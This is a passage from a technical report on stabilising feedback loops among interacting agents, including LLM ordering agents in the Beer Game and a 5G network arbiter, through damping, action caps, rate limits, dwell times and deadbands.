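In the opposing loop, with a gain of −2.25, the undamped eigenvalues are ±1.5i, where i is the square root of −1. The damped ones have a size of

√((1 − s)² + 2.25·s²)

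This is below 1 when s is below 2/(1 + 2.25), or about 0.615. The deviation shrinks fastest, by 17% per step, when s is half that value, about 0.31. The agents settle more slowly if damping is stronger, because they move less at each step, or if it is weaker, because they overshoot.

In the reinforcing loop, with a gain of +2.25, the undamped eigenvalues are 1.5 and −1.5. Damping changes them to 1 + 0.5s and 1 − 2.5s. The first is above 1 for every positive s, so damping slows the runaway growth but never stops it. The table shows both loops with s = 0.3, again starting from a draft that is 100 words too long.

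| Step | x, opposing | y, opposing | x, reinforcing | y, reinforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.29 | −0.63 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −0.57 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.31 | −0.36 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 6 | −0.32 | 0.09 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 12 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 2.68 | 2.68 |

The draft gets shorter in both loops for the first two steps. Someone who tested the reinforcing loop briefly and watched only the draft would conclude that damping had worked.

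Damping fails here because it slows an agent's move toward its preferred response without changing that response. Once both agents are one unit too high, each prefers to be 1.5 units too high, so even a partial move toward that preference increases the deviation. The deviation doubles about every 1.7 steps with no damping, every 5 steps with s = 0.3 and every 14 steps with s = 0.1. Similarly, if bordeebook had moved only a tenth of the way to its preferred price each day, the price of the book about flies would still have risen toward the millions, but it would have doubled every 26 days instead of every 3.

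To stop a reinforcing loop, a designer has to change the preferred response. Lowering a from 1.5 to 0.6 reduces the gain to 0.9, and the deviation then dies out with or without damping. So the designer needs to know the sign of the loop before choosing damping. Where the sign is unknown, damping at least slows the growth, which gives someone more time to notice it and intervene.

The same formula applies to larger groups. A small enough s will stabilise any pattern whose eigenvalue has a real part below 1, but no s will stabilise a pattern whose eigenvalue has a real part of 1 or more. When the eleven agents competing for charging slots all move together, their eigenvalue is −1.5, and damping changes it to 1 − 2.5s. Any s below 0.8 stabilises the group, and with s = 0.6 every disturbance shrinks by at least half at each step.

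An owner who controls only one of the two agents can also use damping. If the writer damps its moves and the editor does not, the opposing loop is stable for any s below about 0.44. In the reinforcing loop, damping fails whether one agent or both use it. All these limits assume that both agents move at once, and they change if the agents take turns.

### The forms damping takes

Damping an agent that learns by adjusting numbers usually means lowering its learning rate, or step size, which sets how far each new result shifts the agent's behaviour. LLM agents that adapt through their context have no such setting. The software around them can still damp numerical outputs, such as a price, order size or budget, by applying only part of each change in the model's output. It cannot partly apply a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to delete a file.

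Inertia is the same rule seen from the other side, since the agent carries over part of its previous action. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe an example from a cruise controller. When another car cuts in ahead, the measured gap suddenly shrinks, and the controller would brake hard even if the new car is pulling away. The software therefore blends the new command with the previous one:

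command = α·(previous command) + (1 − α)·(new command)

Here 1 − α serves as s. The software makes α larger when the gap is long and the car ahead is not getting closer, so it damps most when braking is least urgent. In one case on a real road when another car cut in, the blending lasted 2.9 seconds and removed most of the jolt.

A company can smooth its orders in the same way, by ordering a mixture of last week's quantity and the quantity it now prefers. But some oscillations call for a different kind of damping, in which the agent reacts to how fast things are changing. Suppose an agent runs a warehouse. Let I be the surplus stock and v the amount by which weekly deliveries exceed weekly sales, so that I_next = I + v. Each week the agent lowers deliveries in proportion to the surplus:

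v_next = v − k·I

This oscillates with growing swings for every positive k. When the surplus finally reaches zero, deliveries are still far below sales, so the stock keeps falling. A smaller k only slows the growth, from about 5% a week at k = 0.1 to 2.5% at k = 0.05. The agent can cure the problem by also reacting to v, the rate at which the stock is changing:

v_next = v − k·I − c·v

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the swings shrink by about 11% a week, because the agent starts restoring deliveries before the surplus is gone. The drawback is that rates of change are noisy. If two stock counts have independent errors of equal variance, the error in their difference has twice that variance.

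### The Ripple Effect Protocol

Agents can also react early if they know how others are about to respond. In *Ripple Effect Protocol*, a paper from MIT and Cisco, Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) propose that agents share "sensitivities" along with their decisions. A sensitivity describes how a decision would change if conditions changed. For example, a supplier might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%. In the two-agent model, this means sharing both *a* and *x* with the other agent.

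Software running alongside each agent combines neighbouring agents' sensitivities and uses them to adjust shared variables, such as a target stock level, by a chosen step size. The agent checks these variables before its next decision. Sensitivities are rates of change with respect to conditions, but like rates of change over time, they let agents act on where the group is heading instead of where it was.

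Chopra and colleagues tested the protocol on a fishing game in which 12 LLM agents each ran a company and chose how many boats to send into shared waters over eight seasons. In the comparison group, agents sent one another their decisions and reasons as plain messages. Both groups used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model. The protocol raised a sustainability index by 25.2% and a measure of the fish population's health by 28.9%, averaged over five trials. Only the companies in the comparison group lost money.

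However, overfishing depleted the stock in both groups. The protocol only delayed the collapse, by keeping the sustainability index above the fishery's survival threshold for two seasons longer. Damping would have the same effect on a reinforcing loop, and the game may well contain one, since companies send more boats for fear of being left behind. But the experiment did not measure the loop's gain, so this explanation is a guess.

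The simulated fishery that MIT Media Lab describes also tested this protocol, with six agents and 35 rounds. The fish population crashed early in both groups, then ended at 701 with the protocol and 29 with plain messages. Agents using the protocol also caught more fish overall (4,480 against 3,454) and earned more ($44,100 against $25,324). MIT Media Lab doesn't report the number of trials, so chance could explain part of the gap.

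The protocol did better in a supply-chain game, where the main problem was oscillation. Customer demand doubled in the fourth round, and each company saw only its own stock and its neighbour's orders. Orders settled within three or four rounds with the protocol, compared with more than ten with plain messages. Total cost fell 41.8%, from $7,300 to $4,251.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of damping. Agents using the protocol had both better information and a rule that adjusted shared targets step by step, and either could have produced the gains. Chopra and colleagues also assume that agents cooperate and act in synchronised rounds. An agent that misreported its sensitivity could mislead its neighbours.

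### Learning rates in congestion games

The clearest theory of damping comes from games in which many people choose between two roads. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies N drivers whose travel time on each road is proportional to the traffic there. Each day the drivers shift towards the road that was faster the day before. They use a standard learning method called multiplicative weights. It multiplies the probability of choosing each road by a factor that falls as the road's travel time rises, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

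Let p be the share of drivers on the first road and q the share at which both roads cost the same. The whole system reduces to one equation:

p_next = p / (p + (1 − p)·e^(L·(p − q)))

The number L is the effective step size. It is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of drivers, because more drivers mean larger differences in cost. Near q, each day multiplies a small deviation by 1 − L·q·(1 − q). This is an opposing loop, since a crowded road drives people away, and it settles only if

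L < 2 / (q·(1 − q))

For an even split, q = 0.5 and the limit is 8. At L = 4 a small deviation vanishes almost at once. At L = 6 the drivers overshoot the even split each day by half the previous day's deviation, but they still settle. At L = 12 they end up in a two-day cycle, with 7% of drivers on the first road one day and 93% the next.

If the natural split is uneven, a large enough L produces chaos instead of a simple cycle. Both are hard to see in the average share of drivers on each road, which still converges exactly to q over many days. But they raise the average cost, which at L = 12 with an even split is about 74% above the optimum and approaches twice the optimum as L grows.

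Chotibut and colleagues prove that for any fixed learning rate, however small, the system becomes unstable once demand is high enough. A learning rate that is safe for one group can therefore be unsafe for a larger one, even if no agent changes. Lowering the rate over time doesn't solve the problem if the population keeps growing.

Later papers extend the result to other learning methods and another pair of roads. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) covers a wider family of learning rules. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) proves that chaos occurs at a large constant step size when one road gets congested and the other always costs the same. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) finds chaos even under plain gradient descent, in which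 each update moves directly down the slope of the cost.

Piliouras and colleagues also study two identical roads where delay rises with the d-th power of traffic. The average delay over the resulting cycle can then approach 2^d times the optimum, or 16 times when d = 4. As in the two-agent model, the group settles fastest when the learning rate is half the stability limit. But to find that value, an agent would have to know how many other agents there are and how steeply delay rises. With d = 4, the learning rate must be 16 times smaller each time the population doubles. If the rate is small enough to be safe in the worst case, agents hardly respond to the delays they experience.

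These proofs cover simple learning rules, and LLM agents may not follow any fixed rule. But the instability requires only that a large group overreact together to the same crowding, as the agents competing for charging slots do.

### Traffic waves

Road experiments test damping on physical feedback. In dense traffic, a driver who gets slightly too close brakes a little harder than the car ahead, and the next driver brakes harder still, until cars further back have to stop. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues reproduced such waves with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres long. They asked the drivers to close any gap that opened in front of them, then tried to remove the waves by controlling the speed of a single car.

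That car drove steadily at about the average speed of traffic. It let the gap grow when the car ahead sped up and shrink when the car ahead slowed. This damps a wave because a wave is an oscillation around that average. A lasting change in the speed of traffic would still have changed the controlled car's speed eventually.

One car can be enough because the ring is a single loop, so the gains of all the cars multiply. If each of 20 drivers enlarges a change in speed by 3%, together they enlarge it by 81%. Adding a twenty-first car that passes on less than 55% of the change brings the loop's total gain below 1.

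The table compares each experiment's best period of control with the period after waves had appeared.

| How the car chose its speed | Spread of speeds | Fuel use | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer held a speed set by the researchers | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| Trained driver held a speed set by the researchers | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| Computer used its own average speed over 38 seconds | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

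In the first experiment, the best speed was 7.5 metres per second. When the researchers raised it to 8, the car kept catching up with the traffic ahead and had to brake, and the wave returned. The wave faded again when they went back to 7.5, and reappeared when a human driver took over. These reversals are good evidence that the controlled car caused the change. The controller that relied on a 38-second average was the only one to reduce traffic flow, possibly because it reacted to old data. But there was only one run of each kind, and the run with this controller had an extra car, so other explanations are possible.

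In November 2022, a larger group of researchers tested the idea with 100 automated cars on Interstate 24, a busy motorway near Nashville. A central planner sent target speeds to the cars, and 97 of them ran a policy trained by reinforcement learning that adjusted the car's ordinary cruise control. According to Lee and colleagues, the planner's outside traffic data was about three minutes old, so the software had to estimate current conditions. One participant told INFORMS (2023), a professional society for operations research, that the algorithms had saved more than 15% of energy on average in simulations, which the road test was meant to check. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) presents results from simulation and the road and discusses the benefits for traffic flow.

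The most detailed measurements are of one of the remaining cars, whose controller was designed from mathematical models. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) used roadside cameras to track it through a stop-and-go wave. Speed variance was 52% lower among vehicles up to 400 metres behind the car than among those up to 1,400 metres ahead. Oscillations began to return about 600 metres behind the car, and over the full 1,400 metres behind it, the variance was 5% higher than ahead.

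The wave met the controlled car on every lap of the ring, so the car could damp it repeatedly. On the motorway, the wave passed the car only once, and human drivers further back could build it up again. A single damped agent can therefore stabilise a closed loop, but in a long chain it may reduce fluctuations only nearby.

Hayat and colleagues could not establish how the wave would have developed without the car. They compared traffic ahead with traffic behind, and one lane with another, during one wave on one morning. But waves can grow or fade on their own, and lanes differ. The team could also change the fleet's controllers between days in response to the previous day's data, so comparing days would mix the effect of damping with the effects of changes in the software and the traffic.

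### Does damping make a group too slow?

Damping also slows an agent's response to changes it should follow. If a publisher permanently wants longer reports, a writer with s = 0.1 will take many drafts to reach the new length. The table shows how many steps it takes to cover 90% of the distance to a new resting point, for one agent that nobody responds to and for the pair in the opposing loop.

| s | One agent alone | Pair in the opposing loop |
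|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 1 | Never settles |
| 0.6 | 3 | 152 |
| 0.31 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 26 |

The objection is correct for the agent alone, because more damping always slows it down. But moderate damping makes the pair faster, because agents that keep overshooting never reach their target. More damping slows the pair down only below about 0.31. The objection therefore applies to damping agents that are not part of an unstable loop, and to damping agents in such a loop more than they need.

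How much harm damping does also depends on what happens while the agents catch up. An agent can safely take 13 steps to adjust the length of a report, but a car has to respond sooner to avoid a collision. The blending rule that Lee and colleagues describe weakens the damping as the situation becomes more urgent. An AI purchasing agent could similarly smooth routine orders but respond fully when stock is about to run out. However, one large disturbance can make every agent treat the situation as urgent at the same time, which returns the loop to its full gain.

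## Capping the size of actions

Unlike damping, a cap changes only actions that exceed it. The agent works out its preferred action p as before. If p lies between −C and C, where C is the cap, the agent takes it. Otherwise it takes C or −C, whichever is nearer to p. A purchasing agent with a cap of 100 units orders 40 when its preferred order is 40, and 100 when its preferred order is 5,000.

Caps differ in what they measure, and each kind leaves some way around it.

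| Form of cap | What it limits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order size | Each single action | Many orders in a row |
| Position limit | The total an agent holds at any time | Rapid buying and selling below the limit |
| Budget | Total spending over a period | One huge purchase at the start |
| Bound on price moves | The change from the last price | Steady growth at the permitted rate |

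In the case of the two Amazon booksellers, a limit of 5% a day on bordeebook's price increases would still have let the price of the book about flies double every two weeks. A ceiling of $200 would have stopped the growth, with bordeebook at $200 and profnath at $199.66.

Once an agent has spent its whole budget, it cannot respond to anything. This breaks the feedback loop but also leaves the agent unable to meet a real need.

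### A cap in the two-agent model

Suppose the writer and the editor can each move at most 10 units from the resting point, which for the writer means 1,000 words. Both still respond with a strength of 1.5, and both start one unit above the resting point.

| Step | x, opposing | y, opposing | x and y, reinforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −2.25 | −2.25 | 2.25 |
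| 3 | −3.38 | 3.38 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 7.59 | −7.59 | 7.59 |
| 6 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| 7 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |

For the first five steps, the deviations grow exactly as they would without the cap. From step 6, the opposing loop forever repeats a four-step cycle of two drafts that are 1,000 words too short, then two that are 1,000 words too long. In the reinforcing loop, both agents reach 10 and stay there, so someone watching only for sudden changes would think this second system was healthy.

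The cap lowers the effective response strength, which is the size of the response divided by the size of the disturbance that caused it. This ratio is 1.5 for disturbances up to 6.67 units. Above that, the response is always 10 units, so the ratio falls to 1 for a disturbance of 10 units and to 0.25 for one of 40. Large and small disturbances therefore both end up at 10 units. A lower cap reduces the final disturbance in proportion, so a cap of 2 would leave a permanent disturbance of 2 units. No cap above zero makes the resting point stable, because the loop gain near that point still has a magnitude of 2.25.

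A cap therefore works best as a backup. In the opposing loop, damping with s = 0.3 makes a small disturbance fade long before it reaches 10, so the cap matters only when something unusually large happens. In the reinforcing loop, the designer has to lower one of the response strengths as well. An operator can also treat repeatedly hitting the cap as a warning, since a stable loop should seldom reach it.

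The owner of one agent can limit both agents by capping that one. If only the writer is capped, at 10, the editor's deviation can't exceed 1.5 × 10 = 15. This again requires an upper limit on how strongly the other agent responds.

### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

The most direct evidence on capping AI agents comes from the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain developed at MIT to teach management students about feedback. As Sterman (1987) describes in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, each player ships beer to the company below and decides how much to order from the company above, except the factory, which decides how much to brew. Orders and shipments take several weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1.00. Only the retailer sees what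 customers buy, and the players may not talk to each other.

Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, when they start buying eight. This increase is the only outside disturbance. Yet in the 11 games that Sterman analysed, with 44 players, the factory's orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases a week and then collapsed. The variance of the factory's orders was 5.5 times that of the retailer's. The teams' average cost was ten times what they could have achieved with the same information by using a simple ordering rule tuned for the game.

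Sterman found that a rule of this form explained most players' orders well:

order = expected demand + α·(target − stock − β·goods on the way)

If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. Stock here means inventory minus any backlog, α is the share of the gap the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the goods on the way that the player takes into account. The best value of β was 1, but the players averaged 0.34. They kept ordering to fix a shortage that their earlier orders would fix, just as an agent with stale data keeps correcting an error that no longer exists. Sterman compares this to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. Most players blamed outside events for the swings.

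Players in the Beer Game cannot order less than zero, so their orders are always capped on one side. As in the two-agent model, this cap does not prevent the oscillation.

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, use the name "bullwhip effect" for the way orders vary more than sales, with the variation growing from company to company up the chain. They show that fully rational companies can cause it. A company may revise its forecast after every change in sales, inflate its orders because it expects a shortage, save up its orders into batches, or stock up while prices are low. For forecasting, they derive the size of the effect. Suppose a fraction ρ of each week's demand carries over into the next, new random variation with variance σ² arrives every week, and deliveries take v weeks. Then

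Var(orders) = Var(demand) + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(v+1))(1 − ρ^(v+2))·σ² / ((1 + ρ)(1 − ρ)²)

With ρ = 0.5, the variance of orders is 1.75 times that of demand when v = 0, and 2.9 times when v = 4. Even a perfectly rational agent would amplify the variance of demand in this setting, so choosing better agents would not remove that part of the effect.

### AI agents in the Beer Game

Long and colleagues replaced all four players with LLM agents. Each week, the software showed every agent its own stock, backlog, latest delivery and incoming order, and the agent chose how many cases to buy. In the main reliability tests, they ran the same 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same step in demand from four cases to eight.

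Costs varied widely across the 30 runs, whereas an agent with a steady ordering policy would have produced similar runs. GPT-5 mini averaged $3,927 per run, but its worst run cost $8,644. Llama 4 Maverick averaged $4,026, with a worst run of $8,912. Qwen-3 4B, a small model, had a far lower average of $1,585, but its worst run still cost $2,847.

With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in a given week hardly differed between runs. The wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The spread within each company also grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call both kinds of growth "agent bullwhip". Agent bullwhip appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents must have created the variation.

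### What a spending cap changed

Long and colleagues then gave each agent a fixed budget and rejected any order that exceeded the remaining funds. They intended this to stop panic buying, in which an agent that runs out of stock places an enormous order and the next company mistakes it for a surge in demand. The table shows average total costs in a 20-week version of the game, along with the effect of telling every agent the current customer demand.

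| Model | No intervention | Budget cap | Change with cap | Demand shared, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,351 | −39% | $4,383 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,608 | −25% | $1,765 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,235 | −41% | $1,559 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | $708 | −3% | $678 |

The paper's detailed results label the last model Qwen2.5 3B, although the main text calls it Qwen-3 4B. For Llama 4 Maverick, the cap also lowered the standard deviation of costs across runs from 46% of the average to 37%, but costs still differed widely between identical runs.

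Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, more than any cap did. Even with a cap, GPT-4o mini incurred twice the costs of GPT-5 mini without one. The cap helped Qwen least in the 20-week game, perhaps because Qwen rarely placed orders that a cap would block.

Qwen gained more from a cap over 25 weeks, when errors had more time to build up. Capping spending at twice total customer demand lowered its average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%. Run-to-run variation fell from 26% of the average to 12%. This is the expected pattern if a cap helps mainly by preventing rare, extreme orders.

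Long and colleagues also compare the agents with student teams, whose average cost in the 20-week game was $3,207, a figure raised by a few disastrous games. The median cost of the 11 teams was $1,735, lower than the average for either GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick without help. With the cap, both models beat the median team.

### Voting, information and training

A cap does not improve an agent's judgement, so Long and colleagues tested other ways to make the orders more reliable. They asked the model for 10 or 100 answers at each decision and used the most common one. Neither version removed the wide variation between runs or the extreme orders, and using the median answer gave similar results.

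They attribute this to a poor underlying policy, in which the model overreacts to backlogs and neglects goods already on the way, and say that asking it again only repeats the same reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because an error shared by every run would not make the runs differ. Some small differences must survive the vote and then grow along the chain.

Their mathematical model shows how. In a simplified linear chain, each company multiplies the variance it inherits by a factor of at least

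Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

θ is the number of weeks of expected demand the company aims to cover with its stock and outstanding orders, and λ is the weight its forecast gives to the latest order. If θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, then Γ = 2.6. When each of the four companies also adds the same amount of random variation, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 28 times that of the retailer's. Removing nine tenths of the randomness from every agent would make all the swings smaller, but the ratio would still be at least 28.

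Sharing information helped if the researchers chose it carefully. Sharing current customer demand lowered costs for all four models, by 7% to 38%. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility cut GPT-4o mini's cost by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with these additions than with current demand alone. Telling agents about stock levels or goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

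In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) also found a bullwhip effect in all five models they tested in the Beer Game. Sharing information about partners reduced the effect. They measured the ratio of standard deviations, which is the square root of the bullwhip ratio. For Qwen-2.5-72B, their two measurements fell from 13.78 to 4.45 and from 23.07 to 10.73. GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the agents copying their partners' actions, so a low ratio does not prove that agents are ordering well.

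Changing the prompt had mixed effects. Long and colleagues replaced the instruction to minimise total costs with one that named the costs of backlogs and stock. This reduced GPT-4o mini's cost by 44%. They call the effect on more advanced models negligible, but in their results costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and by 70% for Qwen.

Training the model gave the best results. Long and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen-3 4B, running groups of simulated games and reinforcing the decisions that led to lower costs than others in the same group. Demand in the training games was random, so the model did not practise on the test's step in demand from four to eight. One model learned from the experience of all four companies, and a separate copy then ran each company using only local information.

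| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Average cost | Run-to-run variation | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Spending cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Shared training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

After training, no company in any run ordered as many as 100 cases in a week, even without a cap. Adding the cap brought only a small further gain. So relative to average cost, the cap achieved about the same consistency as training, but training also taught the agents to order well.

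Training a separate model for each company on its own costs made the supply chain more expensive than leaving the model untrained. Long and colleagues conclude that agents need feedback from the whole system. However, their best shared model was also rewarded based on each company's own costs, so its advantage may have come mainly from pooling the four companies' experience. Independent firms may be unwilling to share the data needed for either approach, and a firm that rents a closed model may be unable to retrain it, but both could still cap the size of their agents' actions.

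### How high to set a cap

A cap has to be higher than the largest action an agent might legitimately need and lower than the smallest one that would do serious harm. In the two-agent model, a cap of 1,000 would let a disturbance grow a thousandfold before the cap had any effect. A cap of 10 would stop the writer from reaching a new target length 12 units higher.

Choosing a cap is unusually easy in the Beer Game because the researchers know future demand. Customers buy 184 cases over the 25 weeks, so a cap at twice total demand allows for 368. If demand had instead risen to 20 cases a week, customers would have wanted 436 cases, and the same cap would have guaranteed a shortage however well the agents behaved. Long and colleagues acknowledge that setting limits is harder when demand is uncertain, but they did not test the cap against a larger shock than they had planned for.

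The size of the savings also depends on the game's setup, which has one product, four companies in a line and a factory that can brew any amount. A case owed costs twice as much per week as a case in stock. Where running out is far more expensive, as with a hospital's medicines, blocking a large order could cost more than the excess stock it prevents.

Newer models may also need caps in different situations. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol in a Beer Game where an importer receives its goods through a port. In normal weather, every company's orders varied less than customer demand, so a cap against ordinary bullwhip would have had little effect.

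The agents then received a warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port for three days. A closure would deprive the importer of 12 units of supply, so the expected shortage was 6. Among the simple ordering rules Joo and colleagues used for comparison, the best was for the importer alone to raise its target stock by 3 units, half the expected shortage. Adding 6 brought no benefit on average, and adding 24 cost almost twice as much as the typhoon was expected to. If all four companies stocked up, costs rose for every amount tested, because the retailer and wholesaler drew away the importer's stock before the port closed.

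When a later forecast raised the risk to 70%, Terra's total extra orders came close to those of a rule that covered the full expected shortage. Sol's extra orders were 1.8 times the rule's, Sonnet's 2.4 times and Opus's 3.3 times. On average, the warning made all four AI-run chains more expensive, but with only ten patterns of customer demand, the increase was statistically clear only for Sonnet and Opus. Sonnet's chain lost the most, and its agents took account of no more than 27% of the goods on the way, a smaller share than Sterman's human players did.

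Joo and colleagues did not test caps, but their figures show why it matters what a cap limits, as well as how high it is. The Opus importer's extra orders averaged about three units a day over five days. Customers can buy up to eight units a day, so a maximum order size of eight would have let much of this build-up through. A position limit, which counts stock and outstanding orders together, would have restricted it. The importer would also need a higher limit than the retailer, since only the importer had good reason to stock up.

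Timing is also a problem, because only orders placed in the first two days of the warning could reach the importer before the port closed. A cap that forced the importer to spread its extra order over a week would have prevented most of the useful preparation, and so would waiting for a person to approve a higher limit. Smoothing orders also delays stock that may be needed immediately. One solution is to set a higher emergency limit in advance and make it available only to the companies a warning affects.

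### When a cap makes agents ask for more

A cap on a shared resource can provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Suppose a factory can supply only 100 units and divides them in proportion to orders. Two retailers each need 60. If both order 60, each receives 50. If one orders 90 instead, it receives 60 and the other receives 40, so the second retailer has a reason to inflate its own order. The factory's limited output doesn't stop this reinforcing loop from driving orders up.

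Lee and colleagues prove that retailers in this position order more than they would if supply were unlimited. They do so mainly when demand is high and a shortage seems likely, so orders vary more. The factory can no longer tell how much its customers need. Long and colleagues' game could not show this effect, because its factory never runs short of capacity.

The remedy is to base each buyer's share on something the buyer cannot inflate by asking for more. Lee and colleagues report that General Motors allocated scarce cars according to dealers' past sales. An operator of AI agents could likewise divide scarce computing time according to completed work instead of requests, provided agents could not easily invent work to complete.

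A supplier can also cap how much a buyer may revise its forecast. In one common contract that Lee and colleagues describe, the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later it may change the forecast by up to 30%, and four weeks after that by up to 15%, when the forecast becomes a binding order. A buyer that starts at 1,000 units can finish between 595 and 1,495. The limits tighten as delivery approaches because late changes are harder for the supplier to absorb. The contract doesn't limit the first forecast, so a buyer that fears a shortage can still inflate it.

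## Limiting how often agents act: rate limits, dwell times and deadbands

The forecast contract restricts both when a buyer may revise its forecast and by how much. A rate limit restricts only how often an agent may act or send messages. A dwell time is the minimum wait between changes to a shared variable. Designers often add a deadband, a threshold below which the system ignores a proposed change.

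Rate limits and dwell times have different effects when several agents control the same thing. If eleven agents may each change a price once a minute, the price can change eleven times a minute, and most of those changes will come from agents that have not yet seen what the others did. A dwell time of one minute on the price allows only one change a minute, whichever agent makes it. But the first agent to change the price locks out the rest for that minute, including any with a more urgent reason to act.

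| Device | What it applies to | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | One agent or channel | A burst at the start of each period, or many agents changing the same thing |
| Dwell time | One shared variable | Changes of any size, once the wait is over |
| Deadband | The size of each change | Frequent large changes |

Unlike a cap, which blocks large actions, a deadband blocks small ones. Suppose the writer and the editor both ignore changes of less than 100 words. If a draft is 50 words too long, the editor, which would otherwise request a 75-word change, requests nothing, and the draft stays 50 words too long. If the draft is 200 words too long, both agents respond in full, and the error grows as fast as it would without the deadband.

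Deadbands can also clash with damping. If a deadband blocks changes smaller than 100 words, an agent that moves only a tenth of the way towards its preferred response won't act until the gap reaches 1,000 words, so it may fail to correct errors that it should.

### Waiting for an effect to appear

If an agent subtracts 1.5 times its measured error at every step, the error shrinks to zero when the data are current. When the data are one step old, the error swings more and more widely because the agent repeats corrections before their effects appear in the data. Letting the agent act only on every second step prevents this, since its data then include the result of its last action. An initial error of 1 follows the sequence 1, 1, −0.5, −0.5, 0.25, 0.25, −0.125, shrinking half as fast as it would if the agent acted at every step on current data.

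An agent should wait at least as long as the loop delay between actions. Where the delay varies, as it does with LLM agents, the wait must cover the longest likely delay, because waiting only for the average delay would make the agent act too early about half the time.

Waiting removes only the overshoot that stale data cause. An agent that subtracts 2.5 times its error overshoots by more than the original error at any pace, even with fresh data. Deviations in the two-agent loops with gains of 2.25 and −2.25 also grow at any pace. If the writer and the editor act a tenth as often, the deviation still reaches a given size but takes ten times as long.

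A rate limit can destabilise a system that was stable without it if the software queues blocked actions and releases them later, because the queue adds delay to the loop. The agent that settles on fresh data with k = 1.5 becomes unstable if each of its corrections waits one step in a queue. It is safer to reject the blocked action and make the agent check the current state before it proposes another.

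Long waits are also dangerous when the problem grows by itself. Suppose an error grows by 20% per step, and an agent halves it whenever it acts. If the agent acts on every third step, the error shrinks to 86% of its size every three steps. If it may act only on every fourth step, the error grows by about 4% every four steps. A rate limit on an agent that is holding back someone else's reinforcing loop could therefore let that loop grow out of control.

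### The AURA experiment

*Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) tested a dwell time and a deadband in a working 5G mobile network with simulated radio. Operators of such networks can run control programs from different vendors side by side, but those programs cannot learn one another's aims.

The network had one cell and two devices, each with its own service. Its capacity was divided into 51 resource blocks. A service agent set each service's quota of blocks. It added two blocks for the protected service when delay exceeded 18 milliseconds, and two for the other service when throughput fell below 8 megabits per second. An energy agent set the capacity limit, the total number of blocks the services could use together. It lowered the limit by two blocks when less than 72% of the permitted capacity was in use, and raised it by two when more than 92% was in use. Both agents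 acted every five seconds.

Both agents were simple programs with fixed rules, and neither learned or used an LLM. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang chose them so that nobody could blame an instability on one agent's complicated reasoning. This makes the cause easier to trace, but the experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about AI agents.

AURA is an arbiter, a program that stands between the agents and the network. It accepts a proposed change only if the change passes three checks:

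- **Feasibility:** the quotas must still fit within the capacity limit, and the protected service must keep a minimum quota.
- **Dwell time:** nobody may have changed the same variable in the past 8 seconds.
- **Deadband:** the change must be at least one block.

If proposals conflict, AURA prioritises the one that restores a promised level of service. It works without information about how the agents reach their decisions, and it reports to an agent which check a rejected proposal failed.

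Hashemi Natanzi and Tang set the dwell time to 8 seconds, just above their estimated loop delay of about 7 seconds. Most of that delay was the 5-second interval between an agent's decisions. They estimated about 1 second for collecting data and measured 0.27 seconds for delivering new settings to the network. Because the agents acted every 5 seconds, the dwell time limited each variable to at most one change every 10 seconds.

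Each of the four regimes had five runs of six minutes. During each run, demand on the protected service twice rose from 15 to 22 megabits per second and fell back. The swings in the table exclude the first 40 seconds of each run. A violation is a measurement period in which a service missed its target.

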